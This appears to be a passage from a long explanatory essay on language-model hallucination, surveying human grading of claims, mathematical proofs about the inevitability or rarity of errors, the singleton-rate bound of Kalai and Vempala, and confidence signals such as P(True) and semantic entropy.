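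People are not perfect graders either. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims about research papers. The two agreed with each other about 93% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and HalluHard's automatic grader agreed with their joint verdicts 88% of the time. The human checking took around ten hours, so 3,000 claims would take about 250 hours at the same pace. A large company could pay for that, but most academic groups could not.

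The questions also have to be new. HalluHard's questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them. Private questions are safer, but to run the test, testers usually have to send them to the developer's servers, so it is safest to write new ones each time.

Test questions should also be varied. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more readily when asked about invented artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones. One likely reason is that the training data contains traces of the obscure ones, which are enough to prompt a guess. A test with questions only about invented things would make a model look much safer than it is.

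Two of these requirements remain unmet. No current test has a grader accurate enough to establish a rate as low as 0.1%, since even the two postgraduates disagreed about 7% of the claims. Nor has anyone outside the company checked a random sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI has such a sample, but its simulation looks for fabrication in the model's reasoning, and outsiders cannot repeat it. An independent auditor could take several thousand recent conversations from users who consented, check one claim from each by hand, and publish the number of fabrications and how often the model abstained.

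## Proofs that no model can be right about everything

Testing can show that a model's errors are rare, but not that they are impossible. Some researchers have instead tried to prove mathematically that no model can avoid errors altogether. The best-known attempt is *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024).

### The diagonal argument

It is hard to define exactly what makes a sentence correct, so Xu and colleagues work in a simplified "formal world". Every possible question is a string of symbols, and a function f gives the only correct answer to each. The function is computable, meaning that some program can work out the answer to any question. A model is a program that must eventually answer every question. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, at least one of its answers differs from f's.

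The proof adapts a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. List all the models and number them. A model changes as it trains, so each stage of its training gets its own place on the list.
2. List all possible questions and number them too.
3. Write every model's answer to every question in a table.
4. Choose the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer of the model with the same number.

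Here is an invented example in which the answers are numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **9** | 0 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | **6** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

Each correct answer is one more than the bold number above it, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. A model can be right about other questions, as model 3 is about question 1, but no model is right about all of them. The table can hold infinitely many models and questions, so it can include every program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers all existing language models.

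Because one error per model would hardly matter, the paper also proves that every model on the list makes infinitely many. The correct answer to each question now has to differ from the answers of all the models up to that question's number. The first four models answer question 4 with 0, 5, 0 and 6, so the correct answer could be 1. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, model 2 about every question from the second onward, and so on down the list. A third theorem extends this result to any single program, however slow, so no model can remove all its errors by checking its own work.

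### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is valid, but it works by choosing correct answers that contradict those the models have already given. The correct answer to a real question, such as the date of Adam Kalai's birthday, does not depend on what a model says. The theorem shows that every model fails on some possible set of correct answers, not that it fails on the actual ones. Because f, the function that gives the correct answers, is computable, some program outside the proof's list of models gets everything right.

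Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because the formal world is part of it. Their better evidence is a list of real problems that are too hard for certain programs. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. But a program can avoid ever being wrong by searching for a proof for a minute, answering "yes" if it finds one, and otherwise replying "I don't know".

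The biggest gap in the argument is its treatment of abstention. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. They reply that once it answers a new question, it will be wrong in some formal world. That is true, but again they design that world to make the answer wrong.

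They also accept that the third theorem does not apply to models with search engines, databases and similar aids, which supply information about f that was not in the training examples. This is reasonable for search, but a model with a calculator is still a program, so the theorem may apply to it.

Real models also accept only inputs of limited length. GPT-4 Turbo, which Xu and colleagues tested, could take up to 128,000 tokens. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, so a model can't make errors on infinitely many of them. In principle, a lookup table could contain an acceptable answer to every input, though nobody could build a table that large.

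Xu and colleagues tested their claims by asking models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. Two versions of GPT-4 succeeded at a length of six, but none of the five models succeeded at seven. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so the list eventually becomes too long for any polynomial-time program. But the list for length seven, with 128 strings or 896 characters, is far too short to reach that limit, so the models failed for some more ordinary reason. Also, a model that leaves out a string has not made anything up.

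### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the rest is wrong about infinitely many questions, but its users get a wrong answer less than once in every million questions they ask.

This is the main point of the reply by Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal argument and even strengthen it, by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every possible program makes infinitely many errors. But they also prove that, whatever the correct answers are, training can make the probability of an error as small as the developer likes. There are three conditions:

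- The training questions are independent random draws from the questions that users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There are enough examples.

To know in advance how many examples are enough, the developer also needs a limit on how often very long questions come up.

The proof uses a program that memorises the training data. It repeats the stored answer if the question is in that data, and otherwise returns a blank. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question that anyone asks. But the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, reaching about 4 × 10²⁸ for strings of 20 letters and spaces, and the amount of data needed grows at a similar rate. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method avoids this exponential growth unless it assumes something about the nature of language.

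No developer fully meets the three conditions, because web text contains errors, users ask new things, and data is limited. The proof therefore doesn't show how to build a model. Suzuki and colleagues use it instead to show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see in practice, which must come from the data or the training method. They are right, because the argument applies equally to a model whose users would never see an error.

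The memorising program also never outputs anything false. Its blanks count as errors only because Suzuki and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, have no separate category for abstention. If a blank counted as "I don't know", the program's error rate would be zero from the start, and more data would only let it answer more questions.

### Learning from true examples

Another group of proofs concerns what a program can learn from true examples alone. They build on a 1967 paper by Mark Gold about learning languages, where a "language" means any set of strings. In the recent work, the language stands for the set of all true statements.

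Gold's problem is a game between an adversary and a learner. The adversary secretly picks a language from a list that the learner knows. It then reveals the strings of that language one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language, but it never finds out whether it was right and never sees a string that doesn't belong to the language. The learner succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some point on. Gold proved that this is impossible even for some simple lists. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow the learner to succeed, and they are very limited.

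Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate the difficulty with sets of integers. In a simplified version of their example, the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upward. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues counting upward until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary keeps counting upward forever, and the learner never settles on the right answer. If the learner makes every expected guess, the adversary eventually reveals every integer, so the language is all the integers and the learner has been wrong infinitely many times.

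Kleinberg and Mullainathan then make the task easier by asking the learner only to produce a new string that belongs to the language, not to name the language. In the example, the learner can give any number larger than those it has seen, because that number belongs to the language wherever the starting point is.

They prove that a learner can do this for any list of infinite languages, even if the list itself is infinite. At each step, it does the following:

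1. It crosses out every language that lacks a string it has already seen.
2. It goes through the remaining languages in order, looking a little further down the list each time, and keeps each one that lies entirely inside all the earlier remaining ones.
3. It produces a new string from the last language it kept.

After enough examples, the true language is among those the learner keeps. Any kept language that comes later in the list lies inside the true one, so every new string is valid. The learner makes no errors from then on, although it never detects that it has reached this point.

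### The loss of breadth

The weakness of this method is that the learner may keep moving to smaller and smaller languages, producing only true statements but from an ever narrower part of the truth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model".

They prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a training method could reliably produce a model that can generate every true string it hasn't seen and no false ones. A learner could then identify the true language by checking which strings the model can generate and comparing them with each language on the list. Gold and Angluin showed that this is impossible for most lists, so no such training method exists for those lists. The proof requires a way to check whether a model could ever generate a given string. Kalavasis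 and colleagues show that one exists for any system that generates text token by token, including a language model that uses other software.

This standard is very strict, because a model fails if it has any chance of generating a single false string. Ordinary language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so unless the software removes the unlikely ones, they can generate any text and fail automatically. A model also fails if it can't express any given truth, even one nobody will ever ask about. Allowing it to miss a finite number of truths doesn't help, at least if the training method eventually settles on one model.

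However, the loss of breadth need not be close to total. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measure breadth by density, roughly the share of the true language that the output covers. Earlier methods could end up with a density of zero, but they found one whose density always stays above zero and which still eventually produces only valid strings. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) still has as its central question how broad valid output can be.

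Abstaining is one way to give up breadth, so these theorems describe much the same trade-off as a risk–coverage curve. Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a learner can avoid this trade-off if it sees false strings labelled as false. It can then achieve full breadth without errors for any list of languages. Post-training can provide this kind of information when people or graders mark a model's answers as wrong.

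### When a program can detect errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a separate program could tell whether a model makes errors. Their detector receives an endless series of true statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

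"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that hallucination detection is possible only for lists of languages that a learner can identify in Gold's game. With a working detector, a learner could treat each language on the list as a model's output. The detector would reject any language with sentences outside the true language, and the examples would rule out any language that lacks some of the true language's sentences. The first language to pass both tests would be the true one.

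The integers show why true examples are not enough. Suppose a model says −6, and the detector has seen every integer from −5 to a million. The language may start at −5, in which case the model is wrong, or −6 may simply not have come up yet. (Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the language consists of all the multiples of an unknown number. They say that no detector can work there, but this is a mistake, because the smallest number in the language is the unknown number itself. Their theorem is unaffected.)

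With labelled errors, a detector can succeed for every list. If every possible statement eventually arrives labelled true or false, the detector only has to check whether the model would produce any of the false ones. The label for −6 eventually arrives, and the detector can then tell whether the model is making things up.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that feedback from people is essential for detecting hallucinations. The theorem supports training detectors on labelled errors, but it assumes the detector will eventually see every false statement and doesn't indicate how many labels a useful detector needs. It also leaves out looking a claim up, which is the usual way to check it. HalluHard's grader reads the source a model cites, so it has information the detector in the theorem lacks.

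### No free lunch

Most of the proofs so far do not address how often a model makes errors, though the one by Suzuki and colleagues does. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, also study the hallucination rate, which they define as the probability that a model's output is not a fact. In their setting, all the training examples are true, and the learner has to choose a model from a fixed set. They prove that the learner can fail even when there are only two models to choose from and one of them makes almost no errors.

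In their proof, statements are numbers between 0 and 1. One model produces random numbers from the lower half of the range, and the other produces random numbers from the upper half. There are two possible worlds:

- Every number in the lower half is a fact, along with a large but finite set of scattered numbers in the upper half.
- Every number in the upper half is a fact, along with a large but finite set of scattered numbers in the lower half.

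In both worlds, half of the training examples come from each half of the range. The examples look the same in both worlds unless a number repeats, which is unlikely if there are enough scattered facts. The learner can therefore do little better than guess at random. In at least one of the worlds, it will choose the wrong model more than a third of the time. That model's hallucination rate is 100%, because a random number almost never matches one of the scattered facts.

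The learner could easily avoid failing if it could choose a third model that always replied "I don't know". Real language models can learn to do that, so the example doesn't show that training them must fail. A learner that can output anything could also repeat its training examples, which are all true, but then it would produce nothing new.

To go beyond its examples safely, the learner needs to know something about the facts in advance. Wu and colleagues express this with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of possibilities is. Here it is the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible. If this number, d, is finite, a learner that can output any model can keep the hallucination rate below ε while being as informative as the source of its examples. With a failure probability of at most δ, the number of examples it needs is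 at most proportional to

(d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the facts are the birthdays of a million people. For each person, take the statement that they were born on 1 January. Any combination of these statements could be true, so d is at least a million, and the guarantee requires a correspondingly large number of examples. Learning some people's birthdays doesn't narrow down the others, which is also why Kalai and colleagues' proofs start from rare facts. For facts that follow a simple rule, d can be small.

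### Premises and standards

The table compares the premises of each result with real systems and lists what the result rules out:

| Result | Premises that real systems meet | Premises that they do not meet | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The model is a program | It answers every question, however long; the correct answers may be any computable function | No false claims on any input, if the model never abstains |
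| Suzuki and colleagues | The model is a program | Unlimited training data, with acceptable answers and the same mix of questions that users ask | Nothing; it supports a bound on the error rate |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | Pretraining text has no labels for truth | All examples are true, and every truth eventually appears | Nothing; valid output is possible |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model generates text token by token | All examples are true; there are no labelled errors | No false claims combined with the ability to state every truth |
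| Karbasi and colleagues | The detector can question the model | It has only true examples and no sources to consult | Establishing from true examples alone that a model makes no false claims |
| Wu and colleagues | The training data is finite, and the learner chooses from a fixed family of models | Neither model can abstain; the learner knows nothing about the facts in advance | A bound on the error rate that holds whatever the facts are |

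The proofs cast serious doubt only on the strictest standard, no false claims on any input, and only for a model that has to answer everything or be able to state every truth. They don't apply to a limited domain such as arithmetic, because a program can work out all the answers. Statistical guarantees remain possible despite the result by Wu and colleagues, because a developer who offers one sets the confidence threshold using questions with known answers, and the model can abstain. None of the results prevents a model from making fewer errors than a person, abstaining when its confidence is low, or citing a source for every claim.

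## Proofs about rare facts

Most of the proofs in the last section concern artificial worlds, so they do not predict how often an ordinary base model will fabricate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) predicts that rate from the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

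### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a collection of text mentions people's birthdays ten times. Albert Einstein's appears four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three private individuals once each. Turing's method estimates the chance that the next mention from the same source will be of someone new by dividing the number of birthdays that appear exactly once by the total number of mentions, which gives 3/10, or 30%.

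To see why this works, suppose we draw an eleventh mention and shuffle all eleven. Each is equally likely to end up last. The last one is new if its birthday appears nowhere else among the eleven, so the chance of a new birthday equals the average share of one-off mentions in a sample of eleven. The average share in a sample of ten is almost the same. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) proves that, for a sample of n mentions, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average. A single sample can be further off, but with a million independent mentions the estimate is within 0.75 percentage points of the truth at least 99% of the time, according to a bound that Kalai and Vempala use.

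Kalai and colleagues call this estimate the singleton rate. It is a share of mentions, not of people. In the example, three of the five people appear only once, and their three mentions make up 30% of the total. A model has read these three birthdays, but their share of mentions indicates how much of the source it has not read.

### Why a calibrated base model fabricates

Kalai and Vempala study arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. In their example, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a restaurant called Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews said that it was divine. Reading about other people's lunches would not reveal this. They make five simplifying assumptions:

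- Each training document contains at most one claim of this kind, and all the claims are true.
- The documents are independent random draws from a source that does not change.
- Among all the plausible claims, false ones vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true, and the source is expected to repeat each one equally often.
- The model writes without a prompt.

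They also need a definition of calibration for a model that writes freely. Earlier sections used the word for confidence that matches accuracy, but here it concerns how often the model writes each claim. The model is calibrated if, for every probability, the claims it writes with that probability have the same average probability in the source. For example, the claims it writes with a probability of one in a million must also have an average probability of one in a million in the source.

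The definition applies to whole claims because a model can be calibrated word by word and still write mostly gibberish. Trigram models, an older kind that predicts each word from the previous two, are an example. Calibration is also a weak requirement, since a model that gave every plausible claim the same probability would meet it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the more finely one groups the claims, the more closely a calibrated model has to match the source.

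The argument then has three steps:

1. If the singleton rate is 30%, about 30% of the source's future claims will be new.
2. A calibrated model has to write unseen claims at least about as often as the source does. It can spread this probability evenly over claims that it cannot tell apart, but it cannot withhold it.
3. Almost all unseen claims are false, and the model has no way to pick out the true ones. About 30% of what it writes will therefore be false.

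The exact bound is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3r/f − √(6 ln(6/f) / n)

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model writes a false claim. Miscalibration is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's probabilities and calibrated ones. r is an upper limit on the ratio of true claims to false ones, n is the number of documents in the training data, and f is the chance that the bound fails. With a million documents and a 1% chance of failure, the last term of the bound is only 0.6 percentage points.

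The term 3r/f is a bigger problem. At the same 1% chance of failure, it equals one percentage point if there are 30,000 false claims for every true one, which is plausible for lunches. But each birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the term would be 82 percentage points and the bound would be useless.

Kalai and Vempala also show that a much higher bound would not hold in general. If the singleton rate is 30%, for example, a program could repeat claims from its training data 70% of the time and pick unseen ones at random the other 30%. It would be almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 30% of its output would be false.

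### From judging statements to writing them

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers birthdays, prompts and the answer "I don't know" by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

In the judging task, half of the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can do this task. It judges a statement valid if its probability of writing that statement is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Without prompts, the theorem is

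err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The terms are as follows:

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the source produce statements that the model judges valid.

With prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and |E| becomes the smallest number of possible errors.

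The factor of 2 arises because half the statements in the judging task are errors. Suppose the model misclassifies an error as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the source, and so 10% of the judging task. If δ is small, about 20% of what the model writes must also be statements it would reject. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because there are few valid statements and each one the model rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

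Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining keeps δ small. If a model wrote the statements above the threshold too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above 1 and shrinking the others to compensate would improve its predictions. δ is exactly the rate at which this change would alter the quantity that pretraining minimises. When training has settled at a minimum, no small change reduces that quantity, so δ is close to zero. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

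The theorem covers any cause of misjudgement, not only rare facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it cannot determine whether "out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun came earlier in the sentence. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A calibrated model that cannot break a code will almost always be wrong when it tries to decrypt a message.

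### When 20% of birthdays appear once

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, a model that has trained on N birthday statements has an error rate of

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

With 100 million statements, this lower bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or 18% − δ. With a million, it drops to about 8% − δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated program whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% with 100 million statements, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

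These errors are fabrications in the strict sense, because the model has no information about the dates. Being able to say "I don't know" does not help the model, because it abstains on each question as often as the training text does, whether or not it has seen the answer. Web pages seldom say that the writer doesn't know someone's birthday, so a base model that imitates them will seldom say "I don't know" either.

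The 20% is an illustration. The real figure would be difficult to measure because developers remove duplicate documents from their training data, which can make a frequently mentioned fact look like a singleton. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people will get more errors.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough that they could control the training data. They used 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, to train simple models that predict each item from the one before. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration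 also rose.

They then trained four small transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, on invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. The prediction is therefore right about the direction, but the singleton rate alone would have been about double the actual hallucination rate for the film models.

### Innovation

Kalai and Vempala's result raises the question of whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, answer it using a simpler property. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability it gives them.

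Das and Srivastava keep the assumptions that the training data is true, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They then prove a result in each direction:

- A model that hallucinates must innovate. Everything in the training data is true, so a false statement has to be new.
- A model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. If there are at most K true statements and U unseen ones, any new statement that the model might write has at most a K/U chance of being true. The model therefore hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/U.

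A calibrated model writes statements that are not in its training data whenever the source of that data contains anything the data lacks, so calibration is only one route to hallucination. Abandoning calibration helps only if the model also stops writing new statements.

The size of the innovation rate also matters. If at most one in a thousand unseen statements is true, then with a probability of at least 95%, false statements make up at least 98% of the model's innovation rate.

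This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. The assumption is reasonable for facts about lunches and birthdays, but not for statements that a model can work out. For example, 17 < 124,398 may appear nowhere in the training data, yet a model that has learned how numbers work can safely write it. Much of what people want from a language model is new and true in this way, so the innovation rate of a useful model would greatly overstate how often it fabricates.

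Das and Srivastava's experiments leave open how far the link extends to real models. They trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But they counted a text as a hallucination if a person or a language model judged that it was not a review. This method detects gibberish but not a fluent review of an imaginary meal.

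Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates, because their bound does not depend on the size of the corpus. Without the assumption about how often the source repeats each unseen claim, Kalai and Vempala's bound gets weaker as the corpus grows and eventually becomes useless.

That leaves open how much a model with a larger corpus would innovate. Its innovation rate could fall, because less of the source would be new to it. Das and Srivastava prove that the rate is at least the missing share of the source divided by K + 1, minus miscalibration. But if there are a million true statements, a miscalibration of one in a million is enough to remove this guarantee.

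It is also unclear what should count as new in a very large corpus, since a model can state an old fact in new wording. Das and Srivastava suggest counting only statements that are far in meaning from everything in the training data. In the review experiment, this version of the innovation rate also tracked the judges' verdicts.

### What the bounds do not cover

Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, though their paper's title is easy to misread that way. Their bounds apply only to calibrated models that answer from memory about arbitrary facts.

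The proofs don't apply to facts with a learnable pattern. Arithmetic is the clearest example, but habits are another. If someone eats the same lunch at the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly describe a lunch it has never read about. Many real facts are only partly predictable. A person's name is some evidence of their nationality, for instance, so a guess about nationality will be right more often than a guess about a birthday.

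The proof also doesn't cover facts that appear several times in the training data. The title of a research paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so the singleton rate for titles should be low. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, but the HalluHard results showed that models do invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, the singleton rate is a poor predictor of how often models invent references, which is one of the most harmful kinds of fabrication.

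Models can also give wrong answers when they know the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description containing one detail that ruled out the other. In an illustrative example, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the decisive detail is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still pick Einstein because its training data links him so strongly with relativity.

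Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% when the models had to answer with just a name. In many of these errors, the model answered separate questions about the same facts correctly. Most of the errors are slips in reasoning, not fabrications, but a short-answer test would count the two together. A developer who fixed only the problem of rare facts would still see the reasoning errors.

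A model that has not learned a birthday can also avoid making one up if a search finds a document that gives the date. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make false claims about a supplied document, since a system can check each claim against the text and drop any that fail.

Abstaining is the most general way for a model to avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues state on OpenAI's website that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. In a talk on the theorem, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. The proofs are consistent with this, because post-training can change the behaviour that calibration requires of a base model.

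### Whether less fabrication means worse calibration

Kalai and Vempala write that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. A model can lose calibration in their sense without becoming a worse judge of its own answers. Losing that judgment would be a serious obstacle, since abstaining well depends on accurate confidence.

In the case with a 20% singleton rate, suppose the training text always gives a date. A model could make no errors by giving the correct date for everyone it has read about and saying "I don't know" for everyone else. It would be badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, with a δ of about 20%, because it would abstain on about a fifth of the questions and the training text never does. Yet it could be fully confident in every date it gave, and every date would be correct.

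Removing a model's fabrications about arbitrary facts must therefore make it match the training text less closely, which users have little reason to care about. Removing them need not make the model's confidence less accurate.

A model can also avoid most fabrication with only slightly worse predictions. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the other 1%. Its hallucination rate is below 1%, and its predictions are worse by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is very little for a long text. The model is useless, but it shows that a good average prediction score does not by itself require a model to fabricate.

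The measurements so far do not show that reducing fabrication has to make a model's confidence less accurate. The best-known evidence is the pair of GPT-4 charts from the first section, in which calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that those charts measure a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem. Reinforcement learning also changed many other things about the model, so the charts show that post-training can worsen calibration, but not that reducing fabrication was the cause.

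Miao and Kearns tested the theorem's kind of calibration more directly, by deliberately making models miscalibrated. They trained T5-Small, a small transformer, on biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. In the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions ended about where it was before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy slowly improved but the hallucination rate stayed higher.

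They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated facts and writing them more often, which leaves less probability for uncertain claims. This is a loss of breadth, like the one Kalavasis and colleagues proved unavoidable in their setting. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong.

The effect also depended on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Deliberate miscalibration is therefore an unreliable remedy. Abstention is more promising because it does not require the model to favour some facts over others.

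*Answer or Abstain* examines how a learner should behave when a test penalises wrong answers according to a confidence threshold. For any threshold of at least 50%, a learner that never answers wrongly achieves the best possible worst-case score. At a threshold of t, a learner that always answers can fall short by 1/(2(1 − t)) times as much as this cautious learner, or five times as much when t is 90%. The cautious learner answers fewer questions because it has to abstain on facts it has not seen. A language model could follow the same strategy only if it could tell which facts it had not seen.

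## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

To abstain on facts it has not learned, a model needs some signal that distinguishes them from facts it has learned. The signal does not have to appear in the text the model writes. Researchers look for it in token probabilities, the confidence the model states when asked, the agreement among several answers to the same question, and the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

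Researchers usually compare confidence signals by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC does not measure calibration, but a developer can correct for poor calibration by choosing the confidence threshold using questions with known answers.

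### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Software multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or averages their logarithms so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. This takes almost no extra computation, but the result reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the fact. A model that almost always gives Paris as the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so that each looks uncertain.

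Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by turning the question of confidence into a multiple-choice question. They worked at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their method, P(True), has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A new prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
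3. The probability of the token for "true" is the confidence score.

When the prompt contained no worked examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. They improved when the prompt included worked examples, and again when it listed several of the model's other attempts at the question. For instance, a prompt asking whether "James Monroe" was the third US president also listed the model's other answers, which were Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. The largest model's answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

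Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each training question they sampled 30 answers, and the share of right ones served as the target. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
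|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing stories | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The signal carried over from trivia to other tasks, but often weakly, and the predicted probabilities on new tasks were badly calibrated. It is also unclear how much of the signal is self-knowledge, since a model could score well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally capable models with different training data, each predicted its own successes only slightly better than it predicted the other's. This may not matter much for preventing fabrication, since a model that abstained on every question about obscure people would avoid making up many answers.

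One of their smaller experiments addresses the concern that post-training ruins calibration. A model looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning, but flattening all its probabilities by the same fixed amount largely repaired this on three tests. The probabilities had been too extreme, but the ranking of answers had survived.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model has no information about a birthday, its guesses should vary from one attempt to the next, as they did for Adam Kalai's. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, turned this into a measurement. Their method has three steps:

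1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness.
2. Another language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The software calculates the entropy of the clusters, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

If p(c) is the probability of cluster c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

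The full version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster. A simpler version, which works nearly as well, uses the share of answers in each cluster, so it needs no access to the model's probabilities.

One of their examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answered correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). Suppose, for illustration, that ten attempts came out like this:

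| Meaning | Example wordings | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | "KRAS G12C"; "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | "The EGFR protein" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

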